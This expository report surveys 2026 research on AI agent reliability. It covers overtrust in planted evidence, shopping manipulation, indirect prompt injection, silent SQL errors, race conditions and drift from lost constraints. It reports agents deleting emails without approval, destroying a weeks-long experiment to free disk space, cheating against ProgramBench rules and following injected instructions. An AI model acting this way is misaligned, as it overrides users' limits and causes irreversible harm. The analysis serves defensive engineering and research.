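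Models are more likely to follow outdated information when it looks recent. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a stored note that a meeting was in Room A and a current calendar entry that placed it in Room B. The three larger models ignored the note when it was plainly old. When the researchers made the note look more plausible, mainly by dating it later than the calendar entry, the largest model went from never following it to following it every time.

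In a separate test, a note dated just one day later than the current entry produced most of the effect. The larger models read the dates correctly, which is partly why the false date misled them. Information about dates and sources improved accuracy in all four models, but resolving the conflict before the model saw it helped more. The calendar entry was text in the prompt, not the result of a live call, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about how leading agents behave.

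*When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested larger models in working agents. Its benchmark, EnvTrustBench, looks for an "evidence-grounding defect". An agent has this defect if it treats a claim it has come across as sufficient reason to act, doesn't check the claim against current evidence available to it, and ends up doing the wrong thing.

In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. The agent reads a claim that the address is obsolete and that it should use a new one. It sends the report to the new address, although the old one still works and the agent could have found this out. The EnvTrustBench (2026) website describes another case, in which an agent must block a database migration until authoritative evidence shows that the migration is ready. The agent reads a misleading message that the compatibility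 checks have passed, and approves the migration.

Sheng and colleagues built 55 such cases from 11 scenarios and ran each one five times on 14 combinations of model and harness. The agents took the wrong path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, failed in 55.3% of runs, and the worst in 96.4%.

An agent's performance in one scenario didn't reliably predict its performance in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code never failed the database-migration scenario. In a run that Sheng and colleagues examined closely, it recognised that a downloaded helper program would overwrite the migration decision and checked the current records before deciding. Yet the same model and tool failed every run of a scenario that required choosing the right source for a billing ledger. A company couldn't infer from the migration results that the agent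 was safe to use for refunds.

The harness can also affect how often an agent fails. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in 67% of runs in Codex and 90% in OpenClaw. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source harnesses and found that all of them could block risky actions, but none could force the agent to verify a claim before relying on it, and none kept a general record of how fresh each piece of information was.

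The benchmark shows that agents often skip an available check, even when the task depends on it. The 83.3% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice, because every case contained a misleading claim and the results of each round guided the design of the next.

### Shops that show the price late

Commercial slant can make an agent fail without any false statement. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product. One version of each marketplace presented the products neutrally. The other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdowns and prices that grow during the purchase. The products and prices were the same in both versions, and an agent could find every relevant fact before it paid.

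Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other.

Li and colleagues also tested late prices alone. The search results showed the true, low price of a product's basic configuration, but the price of the configuration the user needed appeared only on the product's own page. GPT-5.6-Terra, with little time to reason, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time the one with the late price.

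Prominence had an even larger effect than late prices. Agents looked at one inferior product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was moved to a sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. In a larger shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6-Sol failed all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. Stopping after a few good options would be reasonable if the first page were a fair sample of the shop's products, but the shop had chosen which products appeared there.

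A different harness recovered much of the loss. It had the model write down the user's requirements before browsing, and it offered a verification tool that the agent could use before buying to check whether its search was complete and whether a missing fact could still change the choice. In the large shop, the harness raised the success rate from 0% to 80%. Putting the same advice in the prompt raised it only to 13%, although in the smaller shop agents given that advice worked nearly as long as agents using the harness. With the verification tool alone, the success rate was 67%. These figures come from a few dozen runs at most. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, benefited little from the harness.

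Sellers can also shape what an agent finds across several websites. Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, invented products and built a set of linked pages for each one, including reviews, expert articles and forum threads. They kept the pages off the public web and inserted them into the agents' search results. Agents recommended the products more often with the linked pages than with single pages written for the same purpose. Each product's pages all came from one product description, so an agent that treated them as separate sources would have counted one source several times.

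### Instructions hidden in results

An attacker can plant a command as well as a false fact. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in an email, a web page or a database field, and an agent that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. This can work because the user's request and the tool's results reach the model as text in the same context. The model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

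*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that a user asks to check for urgent emails. One marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant complies, so the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

In a public competition, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

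Attackers in the competition could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of attack, in which the attacker can't adapt during a run. But a real attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance of success on each would give a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

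The competition has continued, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft, deletion and unintended payments. Newer models do better. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 in a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that runs the competition. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark.

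How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5% of the time without added safeguards. In a coding environment, single attempts succeeded 7.0% of the time without them and 2.1% with them. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent meets, the true rate could still be about 2%.

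Defences fall into three broad groups. Developers can train models to give less authority to instructions in tool results. They can add filters and monitors that inspect what the agent reads and does. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Developers can also design the system to limit the influence of untrusted text and require a check before consequential actions in case an attack gets through. Dziemian and colleagues note that skilled attackers keep finding ways around new defences, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

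A defence that looks for commands may also miss a planted fact. If a customer writes in an order note that the billing team has confirmed the duplicate, the note contains no command, but an agent that accepts it as evidence will still refund C2. To prevent this, the harness has to track who could have written each piece of text, and the agent has to confirm the duplicate in a record the customer can't edit.

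## What goes wrong when agents read and change databases?

A record that the customer can't edit is better evidence than an order note, but the agent still has to get the right facts out of it. Most business databases accept queries in SQL, a language for selecting, combining and adding up table rows. The agent translates a question such as "has anyone refunded this charge?" into SQL, and the database runs any valid query, even if the query doesn't match the question.

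### Queries that run and return the wrong rows

When a query has a syntax error, such as a missing quotation mark, the database rejects it, and the agent can read the error message and try again. *TAHOE* (2026) contrasts this with a semantic error, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result or action that raises no error. To detect it, someone has to know the right answer or check the query by hand.

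Most wrong queries now run without an error. *AskWise* (2026) tested two models and counted the queries that matched neither of two accepted answers. For one model, 276 of these ran normally and 11 failed to run. For the other, 177 ran and 6 failed. Some mismatches were harmless, such as a query that returned the right columns in a different order. But in a sample of 100, 28 used the wrong table or combined tables wrongly, 27 added up or grouped the data wrongly, and 19 used the wrong filter.

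Giving a model an accurate description of the database mainly prevents errors that would stop a query from running. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) gave a model the live schema of an Oracle database. Only 13 queries then failed to run, but another 174 ran and returned wrong results. An estimated 60–70% of those 174 grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level.

### A refund that doubles

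Suppose the agent has confirmed that charge C2 duplicates C1, and now looks up how much to refund. Both charges belong to order A17, which cost $49.99 and left the warehouse in two parcels. The agent also wants to know whether the order has shipped, so it joins the orders table to the shipments table, matching rows that share an order number:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN shipments ON shipments.order_id = orders.order_id
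WHERE orders.order_id = 'A17';
```

The join produces one row for each shipment and copies the order's amount into both.

| Order | Amount | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| A17 | $49.99 | Parcel 1 |
| A17 | $49.99 | Parcel 2 |

The sum is $99.98, and the agent refunds it. Every row is true, but the query has counted the order once per parcel.

The refund amount looks plausible because the customer did pay $99.98 in two charges. A payment system that only checks whether refunds exceed the total paid for an order will accept the refund, and the customer will get the order for free. A system that compares the refund with C2 alone would reject it.

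It is safer to check in a separate query whether the order has shipped, and to read the refund amount from C2's own record. Adding up only the distinct amounts gives $49.99 here, but it would count two different orders of $49.99 as one.

People who write SQL for a living make this mistake too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the official answers to two widely used tests and found four in which an operation such as a join had duplicated rows and nobody had removed the duplicates. They also found the opposite mistake in a database that spread an event's budget over several rows, which the official queries didn't add up.

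A join can also lose rows. An inner join keeps only rows with a match in both tables, while a left join keeps every row of the first table. In an example from *AskWise*, a left join counted friends for all 16 students, and an inner join omitted the two who had none. An agent that uses an inner join to list a customer's charges with their shipments will miss any charge for an order that hasn't shipped.

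### Ambiguous names, units and dates

Two columns can have the same name but different meanings. Jin and colleagues describe a medical database in which the patient and examination tables both have a "Diagnosis" column, so a question about the "doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either. In a billing database, "status" may describe an order, a charge or a refund. An agent that reads "completed" in the order's record can't tell from that whether a refund went through.

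Questions are ambiguous too. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* reports an average of 10 to 12 ambiguities per question in a test of business queries. For example, one question is how many days passed between a visitor's first visit and first transaction. The answer depends on which date field and time zone the query uses, and on what counts as a visit. Emergence AI counted the ambiguities itself, and a stricter reader might find fewer.

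When a request is ambiguous, agents can ask what the user means. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) included 105 requests that could refer to different databases. When agents could ask one clarifying question, they chose exactly the right databases about 40 percentage points more often. However, a simulated user answered the questions, and a real user may not know which database is relevant.

Inconsistent formats cause errors even when the agent has found the right column. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies that were building data agents and created a test with similarly messy data. One column stores contract values as "1500000", "$1,500,000", "1.5M" or a phrase in words. The agents relied almost entirely on regular expressions (text-matching patterns) to extract such values. One pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE",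 and one meant to find a publication year matched part of a book's ISBN. No agent answered any question about a set of patents whose dates took forms such as "March the 18th, 2019".

A refund agent would probably notice if it read 4,999 cents as $4,999, but it is less likely to notice that a charge of 49.99 is in Canadian dollars.

Queries can mishandle dates and times. In four of the official answers that Jin and colleagues examined, the query converted the end date to midnight at the start of that day, so it left out almost all of that day. If a refund period ends on 30 June, the same mistake excludes a charge made that afternoon. Another official query sorted racing times as text, which puts eleven minutes before two. The existing data contained no lap that long, so the mistake had no effect until the researchers added one. A query that has worked for years can therefore start returning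 wrong answers when new data arrives.

### Missing rows and empty results

Many tools return only the first page of a long result. If a customer has 80 charges and the tool returns 50, C2 may be on the page that the agent never requested. The query can also cut off the result. *TAHOE* gives the example of a query that ends with "LIMIT 1" and returns a single row when the user wanted all the tied rows. An agent that looks for the latest $49.99 charge this way will see only one of the two duplicates.

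A well-designed tool or harness alerts the agent when more data exists. The tests by Ma and colleagues saved results longer than 10,000 characters to a file that the agent could open. A success code alone doesn't show that a result is complete, or even usable. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) re-fetched web pages that had once supported a claim. When it treated every successful response as the page itself, 21.9% of the pages appeared to have changed, compared with 5.8% when it excluded unusable responses.

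An empty result is especially risky before a refund, because the agent may refund the same charge twice. Suppose it searches the refunds table for charge "C2", finds nothing, and concludes that nobody has refunded it. If the table records that charge as "CH-0002", the query would return nothing even if a refund existed. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that models commonly wrote queries that ran successfully but returned only zeros, missing values or no rows.

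In the test by Ma and colleagues, 73% of the questions involve mismatched identifiers. In one set of government spending data, the researchers altered the identifiers row by row. Agents that weren't given a hint never discovered this. They made fewer tool calls than agents with the hint and returned wrong answers.

One quick test is to run the same query for a charge known to have been refunded. If that also returns nothing, the query is probably wrong.

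Wrong filters can also return a full page of irrelevant data. In a case from *SGR-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the right US water-quality website but set the wrong filters and retrieved data from the wrong monitoring stations.

### How well agents query data

The best-known tests of SQL writing, Spider and BIRD, compare the result of a model's query with that of an official query. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the successor to Spider, uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. On the version hosted on Snowflake, a commercial data platform, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 23.6% with the lab's basic agent. By May 2026, the best system had scored 90.3%.

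These scores depend on the official answers, many of which had errors. Jin and colleagues used an AI agent to flag suspicious ones and had experts check them. They found problems in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public answers (62.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. They corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and some systems moved up or down nine places in the ranking. The audit used Spider 2.0 answers from August 2025, which the maintainers have since updated.

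Even a correct official answer can go out of date. Emergence AI examined 32 cases in which its system's answer differed from the official one on Spider 2.0. It attributed 20 to data that had changed since the test was created, eight to unavailable data or differences between database products, and four to its own queries. The company stood to benefit from that result, but it published a reason for each case. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), Spider 2.0's maintainers have also found that many tasks allow several valid queries that return different correct results.

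Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look better than they are. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) rechecked 4,320 agent runs after correcting the labels that recorded whether the database ended up in the right state. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

Scores are much lower on tests that require several sources or a conversation. In the study by Ma and colleagues, each of the 104 questions required at least two databases, and the best agent, GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on an average attempt. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with ambiguous requests and follow-up questions, some of which require changes to the data. GPT-5, a model from 2025, completed 8.7% of the tasks in one conversational setting.

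When agents fail, they have usually found the right data and made a mistake afterward. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers from runs that finished. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a plan that could not have worked, and 11% to the wrong data. GPT-5's labels matched a human reviewer's exactly in only 67% of a small sample, though the ranking of causes was the same. *AvalancheBench* (2026) similarly traced 51.5% of lost points to misread requirements, and found that a few wrong intermediate results could make many later ones wrong.

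Luo and colleagues found that agents succeed less often at each successive stage. The best agents identified exactly the right set of databases in 60.6% of tasks, and in 34.7% they also worked out how the databases had to fit together. When they had to run the queries as well, the best configuration completed 17.0%. For example, to answer a question about a song that shares its title with a film, the agent has to find both databases, then take the title from the film database and use it in its query to the music database.

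Specialised tools don't necessarily make agents more accurate. In *InfoMosaic-Bench*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 621 questions about subjects such as medicine, finance and maps. GPT-5 scored 38.2% with web search and 38.6% with specialised tools. With the specialised tools, accuracy rose by 7 points on maps and 10 on video, but fell by 10 on medicine and 9 on finance. Agents chose the wrong tool more often when they had more tools to choose from, and made more malformed calls when tools had many parameters.

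### When the record changes before the write

A correct reading can go out of date before the agent uses it. Suppose the agent reads at 10:00:00 that nobody has refunded charge C2, and issues the refund twenty seconds later. If a colleague refunds the charge at 10:00:10, the customer gets the money twice. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of browser agents, attributes the delay to the time the model needs to interpret what it has seen and choose an action, which can be several seconds or more.

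*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed combining the check and the action into one tool, so that there is no reasoning step between them. Together with rewritten prompts and monitoring, this reduced the share of runs with such an error from 12% to 8%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

A database can close the gap for its own records by checking and writing in a single step:

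```sql
UPDATE charges SET status = 'refund_pending'
WHERE charge_id = 'C2' AND status = 'paid';
```

If the colleague has already changed the status, no row matches and the command changes nothing. The harness should request the money from the payment provider only if the command changed exactly one row.

This command checks a condition. Another common method gives each record a version number that rises with every change, and allows the write only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. A version check needs no list of conditions, but it also blocks the write after a harmless change, such as a new audit note.

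In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They scripted 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, and had another program change the data just before each write took effect. Only some of the changes made the operation unsafe.

| Method | Trials with an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
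|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check the version as part of the write | 0% | 80% |
| Check the conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

Rereading the data just before writing was useless here because the researchers timed the change to fall after the second reading. When changes came at random moments, rereading led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without a check led to them in as many as 66% of attempts in one busy setting. Rereading is therefore worthwhile if a tool offers no better safeguard.

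A condition check protects only against the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the check caught none of them. The version check caught three but missed the two in which the change was in a different table.

The harness should record the version number itself. In one test, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the number came from the model's call, and none did when the harness recorded it. In 43.7% of its calls, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. The write still went through if that wrong number happened to match the record's new version.

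The message a model receives after a blocked write also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When the message reported only a version change and the model saw a possibly outdated copy of the record, it retried 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and its current value. A reply such as "C2 already has a refund" is therefore more useful than "version conflict", although the models in this test were small and leading models may need less help.

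### When the agent can't tell whether a write worked

An operation is atomic if it happens either completely or not at all. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use the word for tools whose reply also accurately reports what happened. They list four ways in which real tools fall short, which apply to the refund as follows:

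- Timeout after dispatch: the payment system receives the request and issues the refund, but its reply never arrives.
- Delayed visibility: the refund has gone through, but the agent checks a copy of the database that hasn't caught up.
- Partial success: the system creates a refund record without moving the money, and may still report success.
- Conflict: a colleague has changed C2 since the agent read it, so the request fails.

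If an agent retries a refund after a timeout, it can pay the customer twice, especially if a delayed copy of the database makes it look as though the first refund failed.

One protection is an idempotency key. A request is idempotent if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. Setting a charge's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out $49.99 is not. The harness can attach a key to the payment request, and a payment system that supports such keys will recognise a repeat and not pay again. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the details of the action:

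$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent}, \text{action type}, \text{payload}, \text{time period}).$$

The harness has to create the key once and reuse it for every attempt. If it computes a new key for a retry that falls in the next time period, the payment system will treat the retry as a new refund. The same happens if the model rewords a note in the request, or if a second agent takes over the case. For a full refund, a key based only on the charge's identifier and the word "refund" would avoid these problems.

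The other protection is to check the outcome. A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action has succeeded. For the refund, it could be

$$C = [\text{exactly one refund of C2}] \land [\text{amount} = \$49.99] \land [\text{status} = \text{completed}].$$

Checking only that a refund record exists would miss a partial success. Someone who knows the business has to write the postcondition, because software can't infer it from the tool call alone.

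Mansoor and colleagues combine the two protections in a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. It works as follows:

1. Send the action with its idempotency key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, return that result.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait a little and check the postcondition with a read call.
4. If the postcondition is true, report success. If the state is still unclear, wait and check again. If it is false, send the action again with the same key.
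5. After a fixed number of rounds, report failure.

The algorithm as printed accepts a clear report of success without checking it, so it would miss a partial success that the tool reports as complete. It also reports failure after its last retry without checking whether that retry worked. A refund agent could then tell the customer that the refund failed when the money was already on its way. It would be safer to report the outcome as unknown and pass the case to a person.

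The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulation with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults with the following probabilities.

| Fault level | Timeout | Delayed visibility | Partial success | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
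| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The next table shows the share of runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened only once. The baseline agent retried after an error without checking.

| Fault level | Customer task: baseline | Customer task: wrapper | Invoice task: baseline | Invoice task: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
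| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, the baseline succeeded in at least 96% of runs at every fault level despite its duplicates, because success depended only on the final state, which could be correct even after a repeated write.

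A separate test on the customer task at the medium level compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried.

| Method | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

Checking without retrying did at least as well as the full method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check. The two percentages in each row add up to 100, which suggests duplicates caused nearly all the failures and few actions needed a second attempt. An agent that never retries would leave more work undone where requests more often get lost before reaching the server.

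These numbers come from a small experiment, with 25 runs behind each figure in the main comparison. Two of the six reductions in duplicates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The baseline agent's prompt also included instructions to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, so an ordinary agent might produce fewer duplicates. The benefit of checking an ambiguous result is plausible on general grounds, but the size of the improvement may differ in real systems.

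Some agents give up too soon after an error. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software whose tools sometimes failed. A run counted as correct only if the agent made every required change and no others. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 55.3% of tasks, compared with 93.6% for people using the same tools. GPT-5.1 often stopped after errors it could have recovered from.

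### Grouping changes into a transaction

Partial success is easier to prevent when all the changes are in one database. A transaction groups changes so that if any step fails, the database applies none of them. A refund tool could use one transaction to check C2, mark it as awaiting a refund and save the refund request with its idempotency key.

The transaction can also lock C2's record, so that a colleague's change has to wait. The harness should open the transaction only after the model has chosen its action, because otherwise the lock would also delay colleagues' changes during the model's processing time.

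A database can't undo a payment by an outside provider or recall an email. It also can't guarantee that a check made in another system is still valid when the write happens. When Zheng and colleagues checked permission in a separate service before the write, 9.1% of trials had unsafe writes because permission was withdrawn between the check and the write.

For work that spans several systems, engineers use a saga, a series of steps, each with a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible. If the refund fails, the tool can set C2 back to "paid". If the refund was wrong, the compensating action is to charge the customer again, which their bank may refuse. The harness should therefore save the request and its key before it contacts the payment provider, and message the customer only after it has confirmed the refund. If it crashes between these steps, it can look up what happened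 to that request before it sends another.

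## Why do agents go off course over a long run?

Transactions and idempotency keys protect single writes, but an agent has many more chances to fail over a long run. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any failed step makes the whole run fail, the agent completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 50 steps about 61% of the time, and at 95%, it completes 20 steps about 36% of the time.

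Small improvements per step therefore matter a great deal. The number of steps an agent can complete half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

or about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. This formula comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who point out that it makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that the error rate stays constant, and the other is that agents never correct a mistake. Neither is true of real agents.

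*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which human annotators had located the first mistake. The runs on software engineering and on computer use (tasks in a command-line terminal) also had a label for every step.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
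| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs that solved the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

These rates show that mistakes cluster, but they don't prove that one mistake causes the next, since an agent facing a task beyond its ability will make several in a row anyway. An agent with the software-engineering rates would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs would contain none, compared with about 43% when they cluster. Since the average error rate is the same in both cases, clustering also puts more mistakes in the runs that have any.

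Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended mainly on feedback. Software agents usually overlooked their mistakes until a failing test or an error message exposed them. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake only about one time in seven. Refund agents often face this situation, because a payment system will refund the wrong charge without returning an error.

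An agent drifts when, during a single run, it gradually departs from its task, the task's limits or the true state of the world. Changes in behavior after a model or data update are a separate problem. Drift has several causes, which call for different remedies.

### Repeating earlier mistakes

A mistake can persist in the outside world, for example as a wrongly edited file, or in the context, as a false statement that the model reads again at every step. Sinha and colleagues isolated the second effect with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

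Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The model got turn 100 wrong more often as the share of wrong answers in its history increased.

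Mistakes in an agent's history can make further mistakes more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. A possible explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible as smaller ones.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Not seeing their reasoning from earlier turns may also have helped. Many current agents reason before they act, so the experiment may overstate the problem for them. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.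 But in realistic tasks it is hard to tell whether an agent is copying its own mistake or is stuck for another reason.

In the refund task, an agent might write early on that C1 is the duplicate and later treat its own sentence as if it came from the billing system.

Running totals seem especially easy to disrupt. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into the context while a model updated a counter at every step. The text harmed the model's counting far more than its handling of the current item. If an agent has to work through 80 charges, it is safer for the harness to count them.

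### Overlooking facts in a long context

A fact can also lose its influence while it is still in the context. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no such loss, but the task was easy and the turns were short.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites earlier studies in which models did worse when the relevant fact was in an unfavorable position, when irrelevant sentences surrounded it, and even when only whitespace was added. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's own earlier output can also make it do worse, even if that output is unrelated to the current problem.

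An agent that has read a refund policy and then 60 pages of billing history may act as if it had never seen the policy. The harness can help by showing the policy again. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this problem from one in which the harness has removed the policy text.

### Losing the user's limits in a summary

When a long run fills the context, the harness usually replaces the history with the model's summary of its work, which can omit things. Engineers call this compaction.

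*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in long programming and research tasks. Compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These agents kept their work in files, which they could reread after each compaction.

The summaries did, however, lose some of the task's rules. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and observable behavior. It must not copy the original, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. These three rules appear only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted about two, although the harness's instructions explicitly called for including constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so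 nothing restores a rule once it is missing.

Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. But these omissions don't explain why some agents started cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the features that users had requested, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without those instructions, which, unlike the features, leave no trace in the files.

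Losing a limit can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions, although the context had grown to about 100,000 tokens (units of text, each a word or part of one). After compaction, the agent received a message to continue that didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 8% of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the limit and 37% of the 75 where it hadn't.

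In broader tests, Wang and colleagues found that compaction preserved only 17% of users' limits on average, while summaries in the real coding sessions kept 81% of users' instructions. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues mostly used open models of modest size, inserted many of the limits into unrelated conversations, and included crude methods such as keeping only the last five turns. But even for limits that occurred naturally in coding tasks, none of their methods kept more than 28.6%.

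### The OpenClaw inbox

The email experiment was based on a real case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

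Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she thought her main inbox might have been too large for the agent to handle. She had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but said she might have missed something.

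Compaction is a plausible cause, because Wang and colleagues reproduced the sequence of events using a summary prompt chosen to match the incident. They didn't examine Yue's own session, so they can't rule out a leftover instruction as the cause. If Yue is right, the weeks of good behavior were weak evidence of safety, because the test inbox may never have triggered compaction.

### Replacing the goal

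A summary can change the task as well as its limits. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the user had asked for suggestions, but the task in the summary was to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails.

An obstacle can also displace the original goal. In one run from Rahman and colleagues' collection, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. An audit of the whole collection found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required and three quarters of which were irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was freeing up space or other resources to continue.

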